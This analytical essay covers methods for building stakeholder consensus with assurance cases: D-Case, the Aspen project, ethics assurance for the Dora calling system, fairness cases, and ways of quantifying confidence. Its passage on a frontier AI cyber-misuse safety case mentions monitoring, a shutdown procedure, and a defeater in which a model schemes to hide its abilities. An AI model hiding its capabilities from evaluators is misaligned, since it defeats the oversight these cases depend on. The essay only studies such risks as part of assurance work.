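Yanagisawa, Ito and colleagues (2013) described an early application outside AI in *A new method of consensus building for open systems dependability*. They proposed that stakeholders build a D-Case jointly, in a way that follows the structure of their organisations, and used the broadcasting system of commercial television stations as their example. They based the procedure on the V-model, a common engineering scheme in which people work down from general requirements to details and then back up, checking the results at each level.

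Yokote went on to lead the Open Systems Dependability Team in the Information R&D and Strategy Headquarters of RIKEN, one of Japan's largest research institutes. The team studies how society might accept and trust proposals based on AI analysis, particularly in medicine, and what to do when someone breaches an agreement. In 2021 it presented a version of the method for AI, called "consensus building with an assurance case".

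The researchers tried it on a question of feature engineering in a data-intensive medicine project. Feature engineering means choosing and preparing the input variables, or features, that a model learns from. The choice can require several kinds of expertise. Suppose the number of past hospital appointments helps a model predict illness. A data scientist might want to include it, while a clinician might point out that patients who struggle to get appointments would then look healthier to the model than they are.

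The stakeholders used an online support system that logged how they built their consensus. The researchers concluded that working online helped people take part and contribute, and that the log was useful. They also concluded that stakeholders could understand what the group had agreed on and how it had reached agreement, and that this provides assurance that the AI meets safety-related requirements.

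That last inference needs a further warrant. A clinician might understand every step in a group's choice of variables and still not know whether the model's predictions are safe. Understanding the discussion would help her find a weak reason, but she would need evidence about the model to judge the requirement.

The other findings concern participation and record-keeping. They include neither a measure of how far people agreed before and after nor a comparison with a group that worked without the system, and a convincing test of the method would need both. At least two of the stakeholders were members of RIKEN. Colleagues at a research institute have less to fight over than a company and a patients' group, and may be more tolerant of an unfamiliar tool.

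### Two years of recorded disagreement

The Aspen project, another DEOS experiment, shows in much more detail how people behave when they argue in this way. *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* (Kuramitsu, 2016) describes two years of work on Aspen, a website that gave students programming exercises. The project had no regulator. Kuramitsu owned the system and coordinated the project, and three people from different institutions joined him: a developer, an operator, and an instructor who used Aspen in her classes.

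None of the three had come across assurance cases before, and they doubted that the cases would be useful. About an hour's teaching on GSN and some ready-made argument patterns were enough for them to take part. Over 40 revisions, the case grew from 4 elements to 134. The software attached a person's name to every element, so anyone could later see who had made a faulty claim.

Participants could also enter a "rebuttal", meaning any challenge to a claim or its evidence. An unanswered rebuttal stayed in the case as a recorded conflict. If nobody challenged a claim, the project treated it as approved by everyone, and all the participants shared responsibility if it turned out to be wrong. Kuramitsu thinks this penalty was unrealistic but made people look for faults.

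The operator made nine rebuttals to the developer's part of the case before the service opened. One concerned the claim that the system would keep its data intact. The developer had supported this claim mostly with other people's experience reports from the internet, and the operator pointed out that a disk could fail. There was no time to change the storage system, so the risk remained, and the operator agreed to deal with disk failures while running the service.

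The participants revised the development claims ten times but the operator's own operating claims only twice. One operating claim was that the servers could "scale out", or take on more capacity as demand grew. The operator had never tested this under heavy traffic, and nobody objected. The service then failed in the middle of a class because it could not handle 40 students at once.

The context of the top-level claim contained a deeper fault, a false assumption that all the parties had accepted along with the claim itself. They had agreed that 100 students would submit their work from home, which implied at most five connections at a time. The class had fewer than 100 students, but they all logged on together.

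The case proved more useful after the failure. The operator had at first suspected the software, and the developer had found some bugs that looked relevant, but reviewing the case led them to the untested claim about the servers. The instructor could also point to that claim when she demanded more capacity. In the second year the project moved to a standard cloud service and adopted an existing teaching platform. Kuramitsu, the project's owner, reports that newcomers could follow the reasons for these changes more easily than they could have from old emails, but there was no parallel project run by email for comparison.

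Aspen also shows a weakness in treating silence as consent. The instructor did not know enough about servers to challenge the operator, so her silence was weak evidence that the claim was sound. Patients would also be unable to judge much of a technical case. A fairer rule would let people record that they cannot judge a claim, and would require someone to find a reviewer who can. Kuramitsu had expected that naming who made each claim would discourage faulty ones, but the burden of collecting good evidence outweighed the incentive.

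### What the case adds to ordinary consensus building

When disagreements arose in Aspen, the participants met in one place to resolve them. The RIKEN team drew on a tradition of facilitated negotiation that long predates D-Cases. The American planning scholar Lawrence Susskind, a leading figure in that tradition, and his colleagues describe consensus building as seeking unanimous agreement, a more ambitious aim than the IEC's. A neutral person typically begins by finding out who has a stake in the dispute. The parties then look into the facts together, explain what they need, and search for a package they can all live with.

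Practitioners make large claims for this approach. CASA, a Canadian partnership on air quality, holds that decisions last longer and are easier to carry out when all stakeholders have agreed to them. It is less clear whether the approach works equally well everywhere. Matsuura's (2006) doctoral thesis, *Localizing Public Dispute Resolution in Japan*, which Susskind supervised, examined whether consensus building as practised in the United States could resolve Japanese infrastructure disputes.

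An assurance case is most useful after the meeting. Facilitators also write agreements down and plan how to carry them out, but the text typically lists what the parties will do, not every reason each of them accepted it. With a D-Case, the hospital can see that the patients' group agreed because nurses would read the routine letters, and a monitoring node can show when the nurses stop reading them. Someone who missed the meeting can also use the diagram to challenge a particular step without reopening the whole agreement.

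Facilitated negotiation is better at handling trades across issues, which is often how parties settle. For example, patients might accept a trial of the referral tool in return for an interpreter at every clinic. An argument that the tool is safe has no natural place for this bargain, because the interpreter is not evidence of safety. A facilitator can also notice that a quiet participant is unhappy, or that nobody has invited people without a GP, whereas a database contains only what its users enter.

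The hospital could use both, with a facilitator to run the discussions and a D-Case to record the resulting claims and reasons. Someone would have to keep the case up to date, which takes time and skill. The Open Group, an industry consortium, published a related standard in 2013 that uses assurance cases to explain a system to its stakeholders, both in normal operation and after failures. But industry use was still limited in 2020, when D-Case researchers were running workshops to teach people how to write the cases.

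## Bringing affected people into the argument: ethics assurance cases

Even a complete record of who agreed to what does not show whether the agreement is fair. The patients' group might accept the hospital's referral tool only because the alternative is a longer wait. The company earns money from the tool and the hospital saves staff time, while patients bear most of the risk, because an urgent letter could go into the routine pile. A safety case is poorly suited to discussing this because its top-level claim covers how much harm the system does but not who benefits.

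The top-level claim of an ethics assurance case is that using the system would be ethically acceptable. Its sub-claims concern who gains, who bears the remaining risk and who loses control over decisions that affect them. Burr and Leslie proposed extending assurance cases to ethical goals partly because they thought audits came too late, after designers had made the important choices. Researchers at the University of York then developed a detailed template.

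### What nobody could reasonably reject

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) sets out an argument pattern, a reusable template that developers, operators or regulators can fill in for a particular system. The pattern draws on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respecting human autonomy. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others. Public and private bodies published more than 80 sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, and many of the values in them fit under these headings.

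Munn calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that their template defines its terms and gives people a way to argue about trade-offs, and that regulators increasingly draw on ethical frameworks. Only the last point answers the criticism that the principles are toothless, and it depends on regulators being willing to reject weak cases.

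The top-level claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues count a use as acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Their running example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The claim covers the use of the taxis because good use cannot make up for unethical development, and because people can misuse even a well-designed vehicle.

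This definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, which justifies rules by what free and equal people would agree to. John Rawls imagined them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they will occupy. T. M. Scanlon instead imagined people who know who they are but want terms that others with the same aim could not reject. Porter and colleagues describe both as fictions, but follow Scanlon because they think real people can keep to a shared aim more easily than they can pretend to forget who they are.

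The test differs from adding up gains and losses. Suppose the referral tool shortens the wait of 1,000 patients by a week each, but 20 patients who need an interpreter wait four weeks longer. Patients as a whole gain 1,000 weeks and lose 80, so the tool is justified if we only compare totals. The 20 could still reasonably object if a nurse could have read their letters at little cost. The company might object to paying for that nurse, but if its only reason is a slightly lower profit, the 20 patients have the stronger objection.

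### Three tables of benefits, risks and constraints

People who fill in the template begin with three separate arguments, each of which produces a table. The first table lists the groups that benefit and, for each benefit, what kind it is, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group and how someone will check that it continues. These entries need evidence, because a vague promise of future benefits cannot justify a real risk. The second table does the same for harms, which include physical injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, discrimination and loss of work.

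The third table covers autonomy, people's capacity to live and act for their own reasons. It includes only those most directly exposed to the system. The questions are whether the system pushes these people into choices or misleads them, whether they can give informed consent and stop the system if it goes wrong, and whether the system responds to what its users care about. A woman travelling alone at night, for instance, might not want her driverless taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. Porter and colleagues think a trustworthy regulator may consent on people's behalf where asking each person is unrealistic.

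For the hospital's referral tool, part of the three tables might look like this when combined:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | A shorter wait if the case is urgent | The tool marks their urgent letter as routine | They cannot ask for a person to read the letter |
| Patients who need an interpreter | Small, because the tool handles their letters less well | A higher chance of a miss | The same, and the hospital explains the tool only in English |
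| Nurses who check routine letters | More time for urgent patients | Blame for a miss they did not catch | The hospital chose the tool without asking them |
| Clerks who used to sort the letters | None | Loss of their jobs | Not counted, because they do not work with the tool |

Porter and colleagues ask how far the table's list of affected groups should extend, and mention the people who mine the metals for computer chips, the workers who label training images, and future generations. They warn that leaving people out to keep the case manageable could become "wilful myopia". In a negotiation, whoever draws up the table decides whose objections the others will hear, so the parties should agree on the list before they discuss the entries.

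### From the tables to a fair distribution

The justice argument uses the three tables and directly supports the top-level claim. It has to show, in three steps, that benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable constraints are distributed equitably, taking account of existing injustice between the groups.

The first step is to remove unacceptable combinations of roles, which Porter and colleagues take from Sven Ove Hansson's work on the ethics of risk. No group should bear only risk. A group that bears risk for very little benefit should receive compensation, and nobody who bears risk should have their autonomy unduly constrained. Porter and colleagues assume that the people responsible for a system should not deploy it if they cannot remove such a combination. The hospital's clerks bear only risk, so the hospital would have to offer them something, such as retraining. The patients who need an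 interpreter get little benefit, but same-day reading by a nurse would improve their position.

The second step is to ask whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Driverless taxis might be convenient for most passengers but useless to some disabled people. They might also displace cheaper transport, so that low-income residents have to travel further to find a fare they can afford.

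In the third step, specialists and affected people, or representatives they trust, negotiate over the distribution that remains, using a procedure adapted from Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Participants go back and forth between their judgements about particular worries, their ethical principles and the technical, financial and legal facts, proposing changes as they go. They finish when nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise to endorse the result. Residents might accept the taxis, provided the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed level.

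This step can include bargains that do not fit in a safety case. For example, the hospital could offer an interpreter at every clinic to compensate patients who gain little from the referral tool.

The bargaining is difficult because the entries have no common unit. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure non-financial benefits, non-physical harms or constraints on autonomy. The parties have to use their judgement to weigh, for example, a nurse's worry about blame against a patient's shorter wait. The template at least makes them weigh both entries openly.

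They can do this only if they have the relevant information, and the transparency argument addresses whether they do. It covers both the decisions people made, such as why they chose one dataset over another, and how the system works, such as why it produced a particular output. Porter and colleagues apply Grice's maxims to both. They treat transparency as a supporting principle because more disclosure is not always better. Too much detail can distract readers from what a developer is really doing, and some information would help an attacker.

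### The Dora workshops

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first trial of the pattern on a real system, Dora, which telephones patients for routine clinical conversations, for example after cataract surgery. The British company Ufonia makes Dora, and 12 hospital trusts in the National Health Service (NHS) had commissioned it when the paper appeared. There was already good evidence on the usual questions. Dora flagged 94% of the cataract patients whom an eye specialist would have flagged, and cleared 86% of those whom the specialist would have cleared. Of 742 patients who completed a call in routine use, 445 (60%) then needed no appointment with a clinician.

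The six authors, three from York and three from Ufonia, worked through the pattern in four workshops. Each workshop covered different parts of the argument, and they used the template to structure the discussion. They found benefits for every group. Patients who cannot take a Dora call, perhaps because they do not speak English, may benefit indirectly from the clinicians' extra time. After one cataract service introduced Dora, its average time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four.

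The group judged that Ufonia and the hospitals had dealt adequately with many of the risks to patients. Unexpectedly, it also judged that people had given much less thought to the risks to clinicians. Hospital managers decide whether to use Dora, so an individual doctor has little chance to consent to it. Doctors can intervene when they choose which patients to put on the list, but much less once the calls begin. This limit comes partly from the system's main advantage, which is that it can ring 80 patients at once, more than any doctor could follow.

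If something then goes wrong, the doctor may take the blame. Kaas and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a machine's failure despite having had little control over it. They also found that a benefit everyone had taken for granted, relieving doctors of dull work, was uncertain. Handing routine calls to Dora might leave doctors with only the difficult cases, which could speed up burnout. It might also deprive trainees of simple cases to practise on.

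The justice workshop turned these findings into proposals. Patients with complicated needs could choose a human caller or ring a number with their worries. Hospitals could state who is responsible when a call goes wrong, and train doctors so that they share in the gains. The group also suggested that hospitals and Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure, and press for clearer law on clinicians' responsibilities.

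The group's finding that no combination of roles is clearly unacceptable is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the constraints on patients and clinicians are not "undue", a question the group had left open. The group observed that NHS doctors already follow many procedures chosen by others, so Dora may not restrict them much further. A critic could answer that the many existing constraints make another one harder to bear.

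The participants also had a stake in the outcome, since York researchers had devised the pattern and Ufonia sells Dora. They report that the method brought out issues which "might otherwise have been overlooked". This is plausible, because the template requires an entry on autonomy for every group in direct contact with the system, which a safety review would not require. But they did not compare the method with another, such as asking a few doctors about their concerns.

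Kaas and colleagues call their results interim. They planned further workshops with patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers, Ufonia's technical team and regulators, and had ethics approval to record what participants said. Those groups could change existing entries as well as add new ones. Frontline doctors, for example, might care less about consenting to Dora than about who pays if a patient sues.

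### Fairness claims and the Turing Institute's platform

The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have also developed a more general method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, and free open-source software for it. Users choose their own goal, such as fairness, explainability or accuracy, and build the case together in the software. Unlike Porter and colleagues' pattern, the method has no fixed set of required sub-claims, so a team can write a case about a single ethical property.

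Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, use ethics assurance cases to argue about fairness. Developers often reduce fairness to a statistic, but different fairness statistics can conflict. The best-known example is COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists called it discriminatory because it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

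Both sides can be right about the figures. Suppose a system labels 50 of 100 people high-risk in one group and 25 of 100 in another. In both groups, 60% of those labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk go on to reoffend, so each label means the same thing in both groups. But the system has wrongly labelled 20 of the 60 people (33%) who do not reoffend in the first group, and only 10 of the 70 (14%) in the second. More data would not settle which measure to prefer, because the parties disagree about values. A fairness case can make the developer name its chosen measure and justify it. According to Kaas and colleagues, the public still had no access to the COMPAS developer's reasoning.

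Kaas and colleagues use the example of a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes are likely to develop high blood pressure. They divide the project into 12 stages, from planning the system to withdrawing it, and ask what could be unfair at each. When a patient's record lacked a value such as body mass index, the developers filled in the average from other patients. This might be harmless, but if the heaviest patients were also the ones who most often missed their weigh-ins, the average would make them look healthier than they were. They say the assurance case has to justify filling in the average.

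They ask the same about the algorithms, which the developers picked because others commonly use them for diabetes, and about the performance measures, which were a software package's defaults. They also consider fairness to clinicians. For example, a hospital should decide beforehand what happens to a doctor who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong. The paper offers a map of such questions as a proof of concept, not a finished fairness case.

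A 2026 project on UK airspace used the same platform for a purely technical claim. The Turing Institute, the air traffic company NATS and the University of Exeter built a digital twin, a computer model that reproduces real flights, to train and test AI air traffic controllers. Their top-level claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for this purpose. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* divides the argument into four links, each of which relies on the one before it: the flight data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the connection to the AI controllers.

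One piece of evidence compares real and simulated descents of the Boeing 737-800. The engineers measure the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. The distance is about 0.15 for airspeed, rate of descent and time to the bottom of the descent. The engineers set no threshold for failure, and begin by looking at whether the distributions appear similar. An air traffic controller who reads the case can therefore see that how closely the simulated descents must match the real ones is still open to negotiation.

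The engineers do not claim to have assured the twin, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they still need. They left out ethics, safety, security and explainability because the twin is only a training environment. They planned a workshop for March 2026 with regulators, government bodies and technical specialists, who are a suitable group for questions of accuracy. If someone used the twin to redesign flight routes, residents under the new routes would have reason to join, but the platform's users would have to invite them.

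### Links to engineering and to human rights

An ethical argument about harm needs technical evidence to support it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, 2025) tried to connect the two. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper combines the York ethical pattern with established methods for arguing that a whole system and its machine-learning components are safe. In the hospital, this structure would let a patient who objects to a risk trace the claim about it to the test on 1,000 letters, and let the statistician see which group's complaint depends on her figures.

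*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposed making assurance cases part of a much larger scheme. It was designed for a committee preparing a legal framework on AI at the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. An organisation would first make a preliminary analysis of risks, then involve stakeholders and assess the system's impact on human rights with them. Finally, it would write an assurance case to show those stakeholders that it had met the goals set in the assessment.

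The version the Council adopted has no assurance case among its main elements. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) keeps the risk analysis, stakeholder engagement and impact assessment, and its fourth element is a plan for reducing harms and providing remedies. The member states' ministers approved the method in February 2025. A year later their deputies "took note of" the first set of supporting materials, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and organisations may use only the parts they want.

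Such a plan can still help affected people, especially if it gives them access to remedies. But an organisation can list a measure for every harm without arguing that the measures are enough. A patients' group would then know what the hospital intends to do, but not why the hospital thinks this is enough.

### Could object, or do object?

Judging that nobody could reasonably object to a system is different from finding out whether anyone does. Porter and colleagues accept this and describe their test as normative, meaning that it concerns what people would be justified in rejecting, since anyone can object to any decision. The top-level claim can therefore be true even if the company complains about its profits. It can also be false when every patient has signed a consent form because they had no other way to see a cardiologist.

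There are good reasons for the test. If every actual objection counted, each party would have a veto, and the richest and most vocal could hold out for better terms. The test also protects people whose agreement counts for little as evidence. Porter and colleagues hold that when powerful parties have dominated a decision to others' disadvantage, the others could reasonably reject it. Some affected people, such as future generations, also cannot state their objections in a survey.

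The pattern still depends on real people. Informed consent is one of the sub-claims about autonomy, and the last step of the justice argument needs the endorsement of affected groups or their representatives. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to take part in the discussion, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep it focused on its aim.

But somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and in the Dora workshops only the researchers and the developer's staff did. They concluded that most patients would have no reason to object. Kaas and colleagues could cite a survey in which 170 patients, with an average age of 76, gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10. The survey is useful evidence about the people who took the calls, but not about those Dora doesn't call. Affected people may also know of burdens that researchers and developers might miss. For example, a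 woman who has to discuss her symptoms on the phone in front of her family has a good reason to object.

The hospital could connect the two standards by treating each actual objection as a possible defeater of the top-level claim. It would then have to change the arrangement or explain in writing why the objection fails. The hospital would judge objections by their reasons, not by how many people raised them, so one patient's serious complaint could defeat the claim. A lack of objections would be weak evidence for the claim unless the hospital had told people about the tool in a language they understand.

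The hospital still judges complaints about its own plan. Porter and colleagues include an independent ethicist who can keep a discussion honest, but they do not give that person the power to stop a deployment. Patients who disagree with the hospital's answer would need someone outside the hospital to appeal to.

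## Eliciting and combining judgements of confidence

Anyone who hears such an appeal will need to know how confident each side is. A patients' group might reject the hospital's case because it thinks the referral tool is dangerous, or because it is 70% confident the tool is safe but wants to be 90% confident. In the second case, more evidence might persuade it.

Confidence is how strongly a person believes a claim given the case, and it differs from any probability inside the claim. "The tool misses fewer than 3 in 1,000 urgent patients" contains a rate, and a statistician might be 95% confident that the claim is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares 95% confidence to that of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20. A company can often gain confidence by claiming less, so the parties can compare their confidence figures only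 after they agree on the claim's wording.

### Logic before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby call their method for building and judging cases Assurance 2.0, after their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A case's developers first build a logically valid argument, then search for defeaters with their critics and settle the residual doubts before anyone calculates an overall confidence.

Steve Barrett and colleagues, who wrote *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* in February 2025, tried the method on the risk that criminals use an AI model for cyberattacks. They started from a template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, and added invented details. One of their claims is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it:

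- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer revises its safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the top-level claim is false.

The times for the three stages, one, five and one, add up to seven only if no time is lost between stages. Assurance 2.0 requires the writers of a case to state such a condition as a "side-claim", which forms part of the warrant. The conclusion then follows by elementary logic, and a reviewer who knows how companies behave in a crisis can challenge the side-claim directly.

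People who write a case for their own system usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues liken them to a defence lawyer and recommend appointing someone to act as prosecutor. The writers first look for weaknesses themselves, then ask colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally ask outsiders. Outsiders have since raised defeaters against several AI companies' cases. In the example, the evidence for the last sub-claim is a successful rehearsal of the shutdown. A critic could object that executives might ignore the procedure when a real shutdown would cost them money. If there are too many doubts to investigate at once, Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with those that are likely to prove right, would damage the case most and are easy to check.

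### Weighing the evidence

Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so the parties have to judge whether it is strong enough to proceed as if the claim were true. Let P(C) be a person's confidence in claim C before seeing evidence E, and P(C given E) their confidence afterwards. The later figure can be high merely because the person believed the claim all along. Assurance 2.0 therefore looks at the change between the two. One way to express it is the Keynes measure:

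Keynes measure = log [P(C given E) / P(C)]

Suppose that the regulator and the company both end up 90% confident in the referral tool after a clean test, but started from different positions. With natural logarithms, the figures are:

| Party | Before the test | After the test | Keynes measure | How many times likelier a clean test is if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 45% | 90% | 0.69 | 11 |
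| Company | 85% | 90% | 0.06 | 1.6 |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities. The regulator's odds rose from 45:55 to 90:10, an elevenfold increase. Bloomfield and Rushby also use the logarithm of this ratio, a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good. Comparing the ratios shows that the company and the regulator disagree about how much the test proves, even though both are 90% confident in the conclusion. If the company is right that a faulty tool would often pass the test, the regulator should be only about 57% confident, while if the regulator is right, the company should be 98% confident.

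Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a software example with invented figures. A program that passes its tests has a 99.5% chance of being correct, but their assumptions already implied a chance of about 98.5% before testing, and a faulty program would pass a third of the time. One reason a faulty program can pass is that the answer key used to mark the tests may be wrong. If engineers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, a faulty program passes only 13% of the time. In the hospital, the two consultants' judgements are the answer key, so the parties could learn more by having other doctors check those judgements than by adding letters to the test.

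New evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely unless the claim were true. Suppose the patients' group is 60% confident in the claim after the test at the teaching hospitals. A second clean test there might have a 95% chance overall and a 98% chance if the claim is true. The group should then multiply its confidence by 98/95, which raises it to 62%. A clean test at the rural clinic might have only a 70% chance overall but a 95% chance if the claim is true, so it would raise the group's confidence from 60% to 81%.

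The parties can't tell from these measures how much evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for the measures and leave experts to supply the probabilities.

### Asking people: the Delphi method

If a hospital board asks its members in turn for probabilities, people may defer to whoever speaks first or has the most power. To avoid this, the Delphi method has participants give their estimates and reasons anonymously, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary. Participants then make new estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle or an agreed number of rounds has passed.

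Suppose the hospital asks five people how likely it is that nurses will read every routine letter within five working days next winter. After the first round, an anonymous participant explains that a third of the nurses were off sick last January. The facilitator might see these figures:

| Round | Company | Hospital manager | Statistician | Patients' representative | Nurse | Mean | Standard deviation |
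|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 72% | 18 points |
| 2 | 72% | 68% | 60% | 58% | 52% | 62% | 8 points |

The standard deviation, which measures how far the estimates spread around their mean, has more than halved. The group has also learned something that the manager may not have known and the nurse might not have said in front of him. But the nurse still thinks the promise has little more than an even chance of being kept, while the company thinks the nurses will probably keep it. An average can obscure such differences, so the facilitator should also report the individual estimates and the reasons for them.

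A drawback of anonymity is that nobody publicly commits to anything. The Japanese agreement database, by contrast, records who accepted each claim. The hospital could use anonymous rounds to find out what people think, then ask each party to accept or reject the resulting claim under its own name.

Parties with different levels of confidence in a case may still be able to agree on a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that combines the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the clinic would miss two urgent patients a year if the case for the tool is right and 20 if it is wrong. With confidence P in the case, the expected number missed is 2P + 20(1 − P). If the parties have agreed to tolerate four, they need to be at least 89% confident to approve the tool. People who are 92% and 99% confident can then both approve it without settling their difference.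 People who are 87% and 90% confident would disagree about approving it, even though their figures are closer.

### A panel of simulated experts

Expert panels are slow, and a different panel may give different answers. Barrett and colleagues wanted estimates that outsiders could reproduce, so they replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They gave the instances 40 different roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst specialising in regulation. They also raised the model's temperature setting, which makes its answers more varied.

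Each instance estimated the probability of an event. In later rounds it also received the group's statistics and the other instances' responses. The process stopped when the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards instances whose answers had varied less from round to round.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Metaculus had posted the questions after the model's training data ended in October 2023, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated on this set, even though the humans could use news that appeared after the model's data ended. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they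 give a 70% chance happen. But calibration is only part of good forecasting. If 40% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which events are more likely.

The instances tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong. Barrett and colleagues call this a "strong tendency", but the p-value was 0.053. If spread and error were unrelated, a difference at least this large would occur about 5.3% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The result is a reason to test the idea on more questions, but it is too weak to justify trusting a panel because its members agree.

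They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber template. The panel put the chance that each was a real problem at between 62% and 73%, except for the possibility that a model schemes to hide its abilities, which it put at 19%. When they ran the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. This shows the method is repeatable, but nobody yet knows whether the estimates are right.

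The instances all come from the same model, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Suppose that a single estimate is typically off by 20 points. Averaging 50 estimates with independent errors would reduce this to about 3 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still be off by about 18 points, making it little more accurate than a single estimate. Giving the instances different job titles and a higher temperature spreads out their answers without giving them different knowledge. A newer model might forecast better, but 50 copies of it would have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues compared their panel with Metaculus and not with a single instance of the model, so it is hard to tell how much using 50 instances helped.

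The weighting is also questionable. It is meant to favour stable and credible contributions, but it penalises anyone who learns from the discussion. Suppose one expert answers 90%, then hears about the sick nurses and answers 60% twice, while another answers 90%, 89% and 91%. The second expert gets 17 times as much weight, and combining their last answers gives 89%. An expert who never changed their answer would have a spread of zero, and therefore infinite weight unless someone adjusted the formula.

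Even a perfect forecast would not be an agreement, because no stakeholder changes their mind or consents to anything when 50 instances converge. An instance playing a policy analyst has no patients to protect and no authority to accept a risk on anyone's behalf. Barrett and colleagues think a mixed panel of people and models would work better. The hospital could use a model to suggest reasons why the nurses might fall behind, then let its staff and patients decide which they find convincing.

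### From many claims to one figure

Once the parties have a figure for each part of a case, they may want one for the whole. The claim about taking the model offline within seven days has seven parts that need a figure, and all seven must hold. They are three judgements of how well the evidence supports a sub-claim, a side-claim for each of these judgements, and the side-claim that no time is lost between the stages.

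If the seven claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is the product of their individual chances. To be 95% confident overall, with equal confidence *p* in each claim, the developer needs *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.9927. The developer can instead add up the doubts, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. The overall doubt cannot exceed this sum, so the developer needs 7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, and *p* is about 0.9929. Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each claim. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts is an upper limit on the overall doubt even if the claims are not independent.

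They think 99.3% confidence would be extremely hard to reach, particularly for a forecast of what executives will do, and this fragment is only a small part of a full case. With more modest illustrative figures, such as 60% for the evidence on detection, multiplying the confidences gives about 20% overall. Adding the doubts gives more than 100%, so that method gives zero confidence.

Overall confidence can be much higher if the parts of the case are positively correlated. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the seven parts, multiplying these figures gives 70% if the parts are independent, and adding up the doubts gives a minimum of 65% whether or not they are. But the same team and budget might be responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown, so a company that does one well may do them all well. If the seven parts were either all true or all false, overall confidence would be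 95%.

Alternative lines of support also help, provided that they are not correlated. Suppose the developer could detect a new attack either through reports from other companies' security teams or by watching criminals' online forums. If either method is enough, the developer misses the attack only when both fail. If they also fail independently, two methods at 91.5% each give the required 99.3%. But if both rely on the same intelligence supplier, the second may add nothing, leaving confidence at 91.5%.

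Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because neither accounts for the reasons an argument has several sub-claims. They now choose a formula to fit those reasons. The table applies some of their formulas to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims are related | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
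| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each stage makes the next more likely to succeed | Product of 90%, 89% and 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the risk | Average | 85% |
| They address the same concerns and overlap completely | The largest of the three | 90% |
| They address the same concerns in independent ways | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

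The parties could agree on all three inputs and still be 45 points apart. A company would prefer the last row, and a sceptical reviewer might insist on the first. They disagree about the warrant, so they should record their reasons for relating the claims as they do. In the seven-day example, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each stage depends on the one before it and that the sub-claims already account for this. The product is therefore exactly right in that example.

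Their new method can also give odd results. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though a doubt about independence is no reason to trust the tests less. By their own rule for lines of support that overlap completely, overall confidence should be at least 95%.

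### The case against quantified confidence

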